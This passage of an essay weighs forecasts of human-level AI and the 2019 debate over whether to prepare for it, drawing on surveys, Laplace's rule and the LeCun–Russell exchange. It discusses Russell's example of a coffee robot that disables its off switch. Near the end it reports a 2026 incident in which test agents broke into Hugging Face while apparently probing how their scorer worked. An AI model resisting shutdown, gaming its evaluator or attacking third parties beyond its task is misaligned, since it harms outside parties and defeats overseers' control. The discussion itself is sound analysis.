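LeCun has not changed his mind. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French publication Alliancy. He argues mainly that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. He wants to build machines that learn how the world works by predicting what will happen in it, and he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to do so.

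Comparing quantities of data is not decisive. Much of what the eye takes in repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth acquire common sense without sight. LeCun's broader point is harder to dismiss, because the most impressive results of 2026 all come from work on a computer, and high scores in mathematics, programming and video games do not show that a machine could lay a table in an unfamiliar kitchen.

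Driving is the physical task with the best evidence. Russell explained to Woodson why one successful journey proves little. A taxi driver who works for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel and should not have a serious accident in that time. A car that made a fatal mistake once in a million seconds would kill a passenger about once a month, even though that rate sounds very reliable. Russell wanted a car to be ten times as reliable as a professional driver, making at most one serious mistake in a billion seconds.

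Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, now carries paying passengers in several American cities. Its own researchers have reported fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads, which meets Etzioni's standard in those cities. Russell's harder examples were Cairo and Jakarta, where drivers don't always obey traffic lights.

There is a similar gap in medicine. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had actors describe symptoms in text conversations, and their system made more accurate diagnoses than family doctors did. Etzioni's AI doctor would also have to consult colleagues and cope with unexpected circumstances.

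In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. He says his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not fix false statements or poor reasoning. He has a good case on reasoning, since the largest gains came after OpenAI changed its training method. ARC Prize's description of Astra also partly supports him, because Astra turned the games into compact symbolic rules, the kind of structure he had said AI would need. But Marcus expected that researchers would have to build in such structure, whereas Astra devised its own notation.

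He is still right about false statements. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model of November 2026 had the best score on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, with 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. If right answers add a point and wrong ones subtract a point, a model could score 54 by getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by getting 54% right and giving no answer to the rest. Users could rely on the second model's answers much more than the first's, but both models would be weaker on facts than their fluency suggests.

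### What would settle the question

To test how much the new methods mattered, researchers could train a plain next-word predictor like GPT-2 with as much computation as the best models of 2026, but without human feedback or reinforcement learning. They would then give it and those models the same tests. Nobody is likely to pay for this. A cheaper experiment would train models at several smaller sizes, with and without the new methods, and measure how the difference in their scores changed with size.

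If the old method always needed, say, a hundred times as much computation to match the new one, more computing power alone would have achieved the same result later. With computation doubling every six months, the delay would be about three years and four months. If the old method levelled off below the new one, no amount of computing power would have been enough. The large companies could make such comparisons from their own records, but they publish few details.

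METR's request for new tests of AI is a good way to judge whether another idea is missing. The models of November 2026 produced nothing its staff could use. If later models, trained by the same methods with more computation, produce useful designs, it will seem that scaling could supply the things on Russell's list. If they keep failing through several tenfold increases in computation while their scores in mathematics and programming continue to rise, the sceptics will have evidence of a persistent failure, which Marcus's examples did not provide.

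## How much weight expert forecasts deserve

Nobody in 2019 could test what AI was still missing, so both sides cited researchers' forecasts. Russell said most of his colleagues expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Etzioni had polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2016, and reported that 92.5% of the eighty who replied placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable future. The two claims are compatible, because Etzioni's figure combined the answers "more than 25 years" and "never", so it included anyone who expected superintelligence in 2050.

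### What the surveys asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known survey, carried out in May and June 2016. The researchers wrote to the 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

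For high-level machine intelligence, defined as covering every task, the average curve reached a 10% probability after 9 years and 50% after 45. Counted from the survey, those dates are 2025 and 2061, each a year earlier than Slate Star Codex gave. A subset of respondents answered a question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average curve reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122.

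Slate Star Codex points out that some respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it no more than a 20% chance by 2100. Where respondents had studied predicted how early they expected it, but seniority and citations did not. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Both groups published at the same conferences and presumably read the same papers, so something other than evidence about AI was shaping their answers.

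In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at random at three AI conferences, and 164 completed their survey (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The researchers avoided terms such as "human-level" and asked what share of paid human tasks AI could perform as well as a typical human. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of performing 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. About a quarter of respondents were recruited at a conference on human-level AI, and they gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than the rest.

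Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran most of their survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, so Russell's book came out while people were answering it. The 296 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The team also resurveyed Grace's respondents and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. The year by which this group put the chance at 50% moved from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they had come to expect human-level AI later. But there was no sign that BERT, OpenAI Five and GPT-2 had made them expect it sooner.

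In 2018, Martin Ford asked the 23 people he interviewed for the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Five declined. The other 18 guesses, all listed in *Architects of Intelligence*, run from Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200, with a mean of 2099 and a median of 2093. Four fell in or before 2040, and none fell between 2041 and 2067. Ten of the 18 were exactly 50, 80, 100 or 150 years away, which suggests rough impressions rather than calculations. The eighty years given by Russell, the most prominent alarmist, also end in 2099, so his date was the average for this eminent group.

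| Source | Asked in | Forecasters | Event | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | A subset of the 352 | Machines could do every occupation | 2138 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 | AI can do 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 | AI can do 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
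| *Architects of Intelligence* | 2018 | 18 | Human-level AI | 2099 (mean guess) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 296 | Machines do over 90% of economic tasks | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 49 of Grace's respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2076 |

### Why wording moves the answer by decades

Some of the spread in the table comes from differences between the questions. Gruetzemacher's respondents thought going from 90% of tasks to 99% would take another 25 years, so a survey about "nearly all" tasks should give an earlier date than one about all of them.

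The 77-year gap in Grace's survey cannot be justified in the same way. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation, so the automation of all occupations cannot come later. Most respondents saw only one version of the question, so they were not contradicting themselves, but two groups from the same field should have given similar answers.

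Respondents may have pictured different things when asked about "every task" and "all occupations". The first suggests abilities in general, whereas the second invites respondents to think of the job hardest to automate. Slate Star Codex noticed that respondents expected their own job, AI research, to be the last in the survey to be automated, in about 80 years. Their forecast for all occupations was some 40 years later, but nobody named an occupation that would take that long. The blog suggests that researchers know in detail why their own work is difficult, but imagine a novelist's work only vaguely.

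The form of the question also matters. A survey can ask for the year when the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year, and forecasters answer the two inconsistently. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who checked the 2016 forecasts, quotes an example from the survey's organisers. The median answer put a 50% chance of human-level AI 40 years away, but when the organisers asked for the chance within 40 years, the median was 30%. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when people who named years gave dates roughly half as distant as people who named probabilities. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so Grace's team averaged the two, and their 2061 date partly reflects that choice.

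A forecast can also depend on how the answers are averaged. Grace's method, applied to the 2016 answers, gives early 2025 as the date when AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games. Zhang's team preferred to take the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve, which gives late 2033 from the same answers.

Respondents may also pay little attention to definitions. Zhang's definition required AI to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks, while Grace's required every task, yet respondents to both surveys gave a 50% chance by almost the same year. When Zhang's team applied its own method to Grace's data, it got 2058, two years earlier than its result for the easier definition. It looks as if people recognised the familiar idea of human-level AI and gave the date they associated with it.

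### A forecast without expertise

One way to judge what the experts added is to compare them with a forecaster who knows only that AI has not yet reached human level. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of success at the next trial is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

Count each year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 as a trial. By 2019 there had been 63 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/65, or about 1.5%, and the chance of another failure was 64/65. After that failure the chance of yet another would be 65/66, and so on. The chance of failing in every one of the next *m* years is therefore

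64/65 × 65/66 × … × (63 + *m*)/(64 + *m*) = 64/(64 + *m*),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. For 30 years this is 64/94, or 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of success by 2049. The chance of failure falls to one half when *m* is 64, so the 50% year is 2083. Russell's eighty years would have a 56% chance of being enough.

The date falls between the experts' dates, 22 years after the result of Grace's main question and 16 years before the mean of Ford's guesses. Even this ignorant forecaster gave an early date a chance of nearly one in three, so finding one plausible didn't require special optimism about neural networks.

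But the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. Before the first trial, when *n* is 0, it gives success a chance of one half. Applied in 1956, it would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, a more extreme forecast than any the Dartmouth organisers made. If the forecaster starts instead with a 1% chance for the first year, 162 replaces 64 in the formula, the chance within 30 years is 16%, and the chance reaches 50% in 2181.

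The rule also treats every year alike, although a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and many thousands did in 2019, with far better computers. Counting effort instead of years gives a very different result. The chance of success then reaches one half when researchers have doubled the total effort they had put in by 2019. If half of that total came in the previous ten years, and effort kept growing at the same rate, this would happen in 2029, and the chance of success by 2049 would be seven-eighths.

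Reasonable-looking versions of the rule can therefore give any date from 2029 to 2181, nearly the full range of dates that Ford's experts gave. The rule also takes no account of any progress short of success. It would have given practically the same forecast for nuclear energy in January 1939, after the discovery of fission, as two months earlier. Each year without human-level AI also makes the rule's forecast later. By 2026 its 50% year would have moved from 2083 to 2097, while the experts' dates had become much earlier.

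### Simon and the older predictions

Sceptics could cite a long list of failed forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists later examples, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction for 2010.

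In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether that was in the 1960s or the 2000s. The experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. But the data did not support the popular joke that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just before they die.

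We learn very little about AI from forecasts that keep putting it twenty years away. Twenty years suits a forecaster because it is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before the prediction fails. But Armstrong and Sotala could study only published predictions, and people who think AI is a century away have less reason to write about it, so the sample may underrepresent longer forecasts.

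A poll avoids some of this bias because it also reaches people who would never have volunteered a date. The earliest one has held up surprisingly well. In 1972, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled participants in a lecture series at University College London, and most of them thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more. This much less famous group was right to reject Simon's second prediction, which still had thirteen years to run.

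### The forecasts that have come due

Grace's respondents also forecast when 32 milestones would become feasible, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Levermore reviewed the list in February 2023 and judged that ten milestones had been met, compared with about nine implied by the experts' probabilities.

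He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. If they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, they would have scored 0.27, and if they had expected everything one and a half times as fast, 0.29. They were therefore about right on the overall pace.

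The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, the proportion that happened, would have scored about 0.215 (lower is better), almost the same as the experts. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, since nobody in 2016 knew that proportion, and Levermore's method of rounding the probabilities made them look a little worse than they were. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts randomly among the milestones, the result was a much worse score of 0.31. AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

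| Milestone | 50% year, forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Top professionals at poker | Early 2020 | July 2019 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Best players at StarCraft II | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | By February 2023 |
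| Writing simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| All Atari games | 2025 | March 2020, though Levermore disagrees |
| Best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |

Even these outcomes are partly a matter of judgement. Zhang's team considered the Atari milestone met when DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark, but Levermore did not. He also marked the high-school history essay as not yet achieved, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay had to earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors, and a teacher could reasonably have disagreed with him. Zhang's team counted only two milestones met by January 2022, when the respondents of 2016 had expected about four. The respondents look too optimistic by that count, but about right by Levermore's count thirteen months later.

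The largest error was in the forecast for the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2016 researchers expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the top student had scored 90. DeepSeek marked its own model and allowed it a great deal of computation, but those details don't explain why the forecast was about 25 years too late.

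Researchers had noticed the change in direction by 2019. Zhang's respondents brought 13 of 18 milestones forward, including the Putnam milestone, which moved 29 years closer. They now expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059. Yet their date for human-level AI hardly moved, and individuals' milestone forecasts did not correlate significantly with their forecasts for human-level AI. This is a good reason to give the date for human-level AI less weight than the milestone dates. If researchers had based it on the milestones, bringing so many of them forward should have brought it forward too.

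Gruetzemacher and colleagues also tested their respondents' judgement by asking whether certain events would happen within three years, such as OpenAI beating a professional team at Dota 2. Of the 157 experts, 41 declared at least one of these events certain or impossible. The group also gave a chance of more than 75% that the computation used in the largest training runs would keep doubling every three and a half months for another ten years. That would have multiplied it about twenty billion times, and the trend had already broken by 2020. The respondents had seen the trend in a chart in the survey, but probably few of them worked out what it would cost to continue.

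Brooks has tested his own forecasts more thoroughly than almost anyone. Every January since 2018 he has scored his list of dated predictions, and he intends to continue until 2050. His predictions about machines that must work in the physical world have been good. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty of the hundred largest American cities before 2028, and they are still far short of that. Musk, by contrast, said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

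His record on AI software is harder to judge. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. ChatGPT appeared a month before that period began, so he was nearly right about the timing, but it is itself based on deep learning.

Brooks also gives most of his predictions as the earliest year in which something could happen. Such a prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected, and it cannot be confirmed until that year arrives. His forecast of no robot as intelligent as a dog before 2048 has survived every scorecard so far, but so would a forecast of no such robot before 2030. The scorecards are therefore good evidence that Brooks understands how slowly machines move from the laboratory into use, but they are little evidence yet of whether his distant dates are right.

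### How the estimates moved after 2019

AI Impacts repeated Grace's survey three times. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed nearly identical, so the answers can be compared over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the number of respondents grew from 352 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the results from 1,580 respondents.

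| Asked in | 50% year, every task | Years away | 50% year, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then shifted 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. AI Impacts drew its 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, which might explain part of the change, but it used the same six in 2024 and the date moved another five years earlier. Researchers' estimate of the time remaining fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, which also answers the suspicion that they always place human-level AI the same distance away.

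In 2024, however, the two logically similar questions still gave dates 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Only about 10% of the people they contacted replied. The team also thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect human-level AI as early as OpenAI's staff did in their vote, a complete sample would probably have given a date before 2042.

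A more recent panel gave a later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

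Newspapers could easily report 2050 as the year by which experts give superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving, but that date leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not arrive this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming it does arrive must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, which puts the overall 50% date at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

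The same panel also forecast the longest METR time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast, made eight months ahead, was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the median forecast.

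Forecasters on the website Metaculus, which scores its users on their accuracy, expect AGI much sooner than respondents to the surveys do. In 2020 they thought it was decades away. In July 2026 their combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Definitions explain part of the difference from the surveys. Metaculus asks about a fixed set of tests, such as holding a long conversation without being detected as a machine and assembling a model car. A machine could pass all of them and still be unable to do many jobs.

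By October 2026 some researchers thought the question was out of date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. In the poll, 22% believed AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who thought AGI already existed also said it needed a breakthrough, at least 19 of the 103 respondents (18%) must have expected AGI within five years despite thinking it needed one. The poll is too small and informal to establish what the field believes, but it shows that Russell's view that a missing idea doesn't guarantee a long wait had become common.

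Some of the most eminent researchers publicly shortened their forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who with LeCun and Bengio had developed much of deep learning, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He then estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. That summer Bengio, who had earlier thought it was decades or even centuries away, also moved to 5 to 20 years.

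Russell changed his emphasis more than his argument. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He still thought important ideas were missing, and described language models as one piece of a puzzle. He had never put much trust in his eighty-year forecast, so he had less to retract than Hinton or Bengio.

### Whether the errors ran one way

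Forecasters erred in both directions, depending on the period and the subject. Simon, Moravec and Musk were too optimistic. The researchers of 2016 were too optimistic about laundry and Angry Birds but far too pessimistic about competition mathematics. The panel of 2026 was too pessimistic about software. Since about 2020, forecast dates have tended to be too late for work with text, code and proofs, and too early for machines that move about in the world.

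This pattern is consistent with people judging a task's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves. Researchers expected a robot to fold a shirt, which feels easy, within six years, but they expected AI to need 34 years to solve a Putnam problem, which nearly everyone finds too hard. Mitchell had made the same point about AI in general by quoting the saying that easy things are hard.

Nobody can yet say whether the dates for human-level AI were too early or too late, since no machine does every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers moved their date from 2061 to 2042, but 2042 may turn out to be just as wrong. The direction of their revisions is still informative. A careful forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next year should do so now, so her revisions should go in either direction about equally often. After 2022 the researchers moved their dates only earlier,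 as did Hinton and Bengio. They had probably been too slow to respond to earlier progress, and a reader of the 2022 survey would have done well to choose a somewhat earlier date. But the success of language models surprised thousands of researchers in the same year, so their revisions reflect something much closer to a single error than to thousands of independent ones.

The surveys are most useful as evidence against people in the 2019 debate who were certain. They contradict both the claim that no serious researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the claim that the field regarded it as imminent. The forecasts for specific tasks over five or six years also deserved a fair amount of weight, since researchers got the overall pace about right. The year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance deserved much less. It moved by 77 years when the question was worded differently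 and differed by 44 years depending on where respondents had been educated, while Russell's eighty-year forecast and the mid-century date he attributed to his colleagues were about 50 years apart.

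## Whether a distant date is a reason to wait

People who agreed in 2019 that superhuman AI was decades away still disagreed about whether to start preparing for it. Some thought the preparations might take decades too, and others thought nobody could usefully begin until the machines were closer to being built.

### Mars and the asteroid

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known case for waiting in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

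Ng based this timescale of centuries on the limits of existing methods. Translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. But in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he also wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough and nobody could predict when one would come. If the timing was that unpredictable, he had little reason to think it would take centuries.

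Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would begin an emergency project at once, because they could not know in advance how much time it needed. He also thought the Mars comparison was false, since companies were spending heavily on more capable AI but nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI research to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

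The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the view that a distant date alone justifies waiting. It is a weaker answer to Ng's claim that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Engineers know what an asteroid is and could start designing something to deflect it, but nobody in 2019 knew what a superhuman machine would look like.

### How long people can safely wait

If a problem will arrive in *T* years and solving it takes *S* years, people can wait *T* − *S* years before starting. For example, if the problem is forty years away and takes thirty years to solve, they can wait ten years.

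In practice both numbers are uncertain. Suppose the estimates of forty and thirty are right on average, but the true values are spread around them in a bell curve, independently of each other. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two-thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the average. If *a* is the standard deviation of the arrival time and *b* that of the time needed, people who want a 90% chance of finishing in time can wait

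10 − 1.28 × √(*a*² + *b*²) years.

| Standard deviation of arrival time | Standard deviation of time needed | Longest delay that leaves a 90% chance of success | Chance of finishing too late if work starts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 years | 10 years | 0% |
| 3 years | 4 years | 3.6 years | 2% |
| 6 years | 8 years | None: work should have started 2.8 years ago | 16% |
| 12 years | 16 years | None: work should have started 15.6 years ago | 31% |

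The assumption about arrival time is cautious even in the last row, given that the experts Ford interviewed named years from 2029 to 2200. In all three rows with any uncertainty, people who waited the full ten years would have only an even chance of finishing in time.

The result depends on people wanting to be 90% sure. Those who would accept an even chance could wait ten years, however uncertain the estimates were. It also depends on the two errors being independent. If a breakthrough that brought AI early also made it easier to control, the errors would partly cancel and people could wait longer.

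Hanson's objection is more serious, because he doubted that early work would be of much use. In his Overcoming Bias review of *Human Compatible*, he pointed out that people have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures. Advanced AI might consist of many small services, none acting on a global scale, as the researcher Eric Drexler had suggested. Protections against a single all-powerful machine might then be wasted. Hanson advised gathering general resources and waiting.

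Suppose Hanson is right that people will know much more about the machines a decade before they arrive. If the machines arrive in year 40, the design becomes clear in year 30. If all thirty years of work require knowing the design, the work ends in year 60, two decades too late, and nothing anyone does now will help. If only ten years of it do, people have to finish the other twenty by year 30, so they must start by year 10. Waiting until year 30 is safe only if the whole job takes a decade or less. Hanson argued mainly that early work was useless, but he also needed to show that late work would be quick.

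### The exchange of September and October 2019

Zador and LeCun gave a different reason not to worry in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helps an animal get what it wants, as horns do, but it does not make the animal want power. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent but largely solitary. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct and would serve whatever goals people gave them.

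LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and Bengio joined the argument. Ben Pace collected their comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that machines with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it succeeds, and it has a button that disables the person. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 1 − *p* and pressing it gives 1. The robot will therefore press the button however small *p* is, even though it has no survival instinct or desire for power.

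LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the example, designers could subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot would then expect 1 − *c* from pressing it and leave the button alone whenever *c* was larger than *p*.

This fixes the example, but the robot could still lock the person out of the kitchen unless the designers had thought of that too. Russell explained the difficulty in a conversation with Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Lists of human values never mention the colour of the sky because nobody is thinking of changing it, but people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A machine that optimises hard will push anything its designers left out of its objective to an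 extreme if that helps it achieve what they included.

Zador doubted that attacking people would be a robot's best plan, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. A robot too powerful to fear this, he said, would have many gentler options, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's argument was a good reason to think that robots would seldom kill people, but not to think that people would stay in control.

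LeCun expected designers to correct mistakes as they appeared, much as parents teach children and governments revise laws. He thought this would be easier with machines because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. If everything else failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He thought the second machine would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

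He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell took this as evidence that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both had a point. Facebook did make the mistake, but it could change course because its engineers still controlled the system and the harm had not been final.

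LeCun thought much of the argument was premature because no AI system of the day was autonomous in the real world. Until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for one, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that people did not need to know how a future machine would achieve its objective to see that a wrong objective becomes more dangerous as the machine gets better at achieving it. This is also his best answer to Hanson, but it does not show that anyone could solve the problem early.

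Bengio took a middle position. He agreed with LeCun that superhuman AI was not coming soon and that researchers might well learn to give it suitable objectives. But he thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues", and liked Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them. He also worried that one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous system even if researchers knew how to build safe ones.

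He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not, though neither LeCun nor Zador had given that figure. If the remaining 0.1% meant the death of everyone alive in 2019, the expected number of deaths would be about 7.7 million, which would justify a good deal of research.

Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about warning time. LeCun expected people to see a design first and then correct small mistakes, long before any machine was powerful enough to make an irreversible one. Warning mattered less to Zador because he thought a takeover was so improbable. Russell did not want to rely on a warning, but he told Pinker that people would probably get some early ones and then either restrict AI or find a way to make it safe. Partly for this reason, he did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI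 would destroy us.

Bengio thought people would have less warning as AI systems and the organisations that own them gained power. When only weak humans made mistakes, the damage was limited and local. A more capable system can exploit a flaw in its objective more easily and do more harm as a result, so people have less time to react.

An incident in July 2026 gave some support to both Russell and LeCun. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. As Russell would have expected, the agents attacked another company while pursuing a narrow goal, though nobody had built in a drive to dominate.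 But the incident was also the kind of survivable mistake that LeCun had predicted, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks.

### Whether attention to the future neglects the present

Dihal, who led a project at Cambridge on stories about AI, objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. She thought the arrival of superintelligence within our children's lifetime was a considerably smaller risk than a climate catastrophe or a world war that would leave them rubbing sticks together for fire. She agreed that some brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed that only a few should.

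Ng had similarly complained that the hype about evil AI was hiding the much more serious problem of workers losing their jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Marcus and Davis, quoted in The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), compared the fear of robots to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have been more useful. Their comparison has the same weakness as Ng's Mars analogy, because nobody in the fourteenth century was spending billions on building cars.

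Even if climate change is the greater danger, the next researcher may do more good working on AI safety. Suppose that climate change is ten times as serious as superhuman AI, that 100,000 people work on it and that 50 work on AI safety. Suppose also that an extra person's contribution is proportional to the seriousness of the problem and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. The extra person would then do 200 times as much good in AI safety. That advantage would disappear once the field had 10,000 people, so this reasoning supports Dihal's "a few", although that could mean thousands of people. It also assumes that early work is useful. If Hanson was right that it is not, the extra person should work on climate change.

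The two kinds of work also overlap. Russell's main example of a wrong objective was software already in use, which chooses what people see on social media. A better way of setting objectives would help with that software as well as with superhuman machines.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) raised the objection again in 2023, after Russell and others signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause. They argued that the letter ignored present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts. By 2026 the threats were less hypothetical, since the attack on Hugging Face was both a present harm and an example of what Russell had feared.

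### The case against alarm

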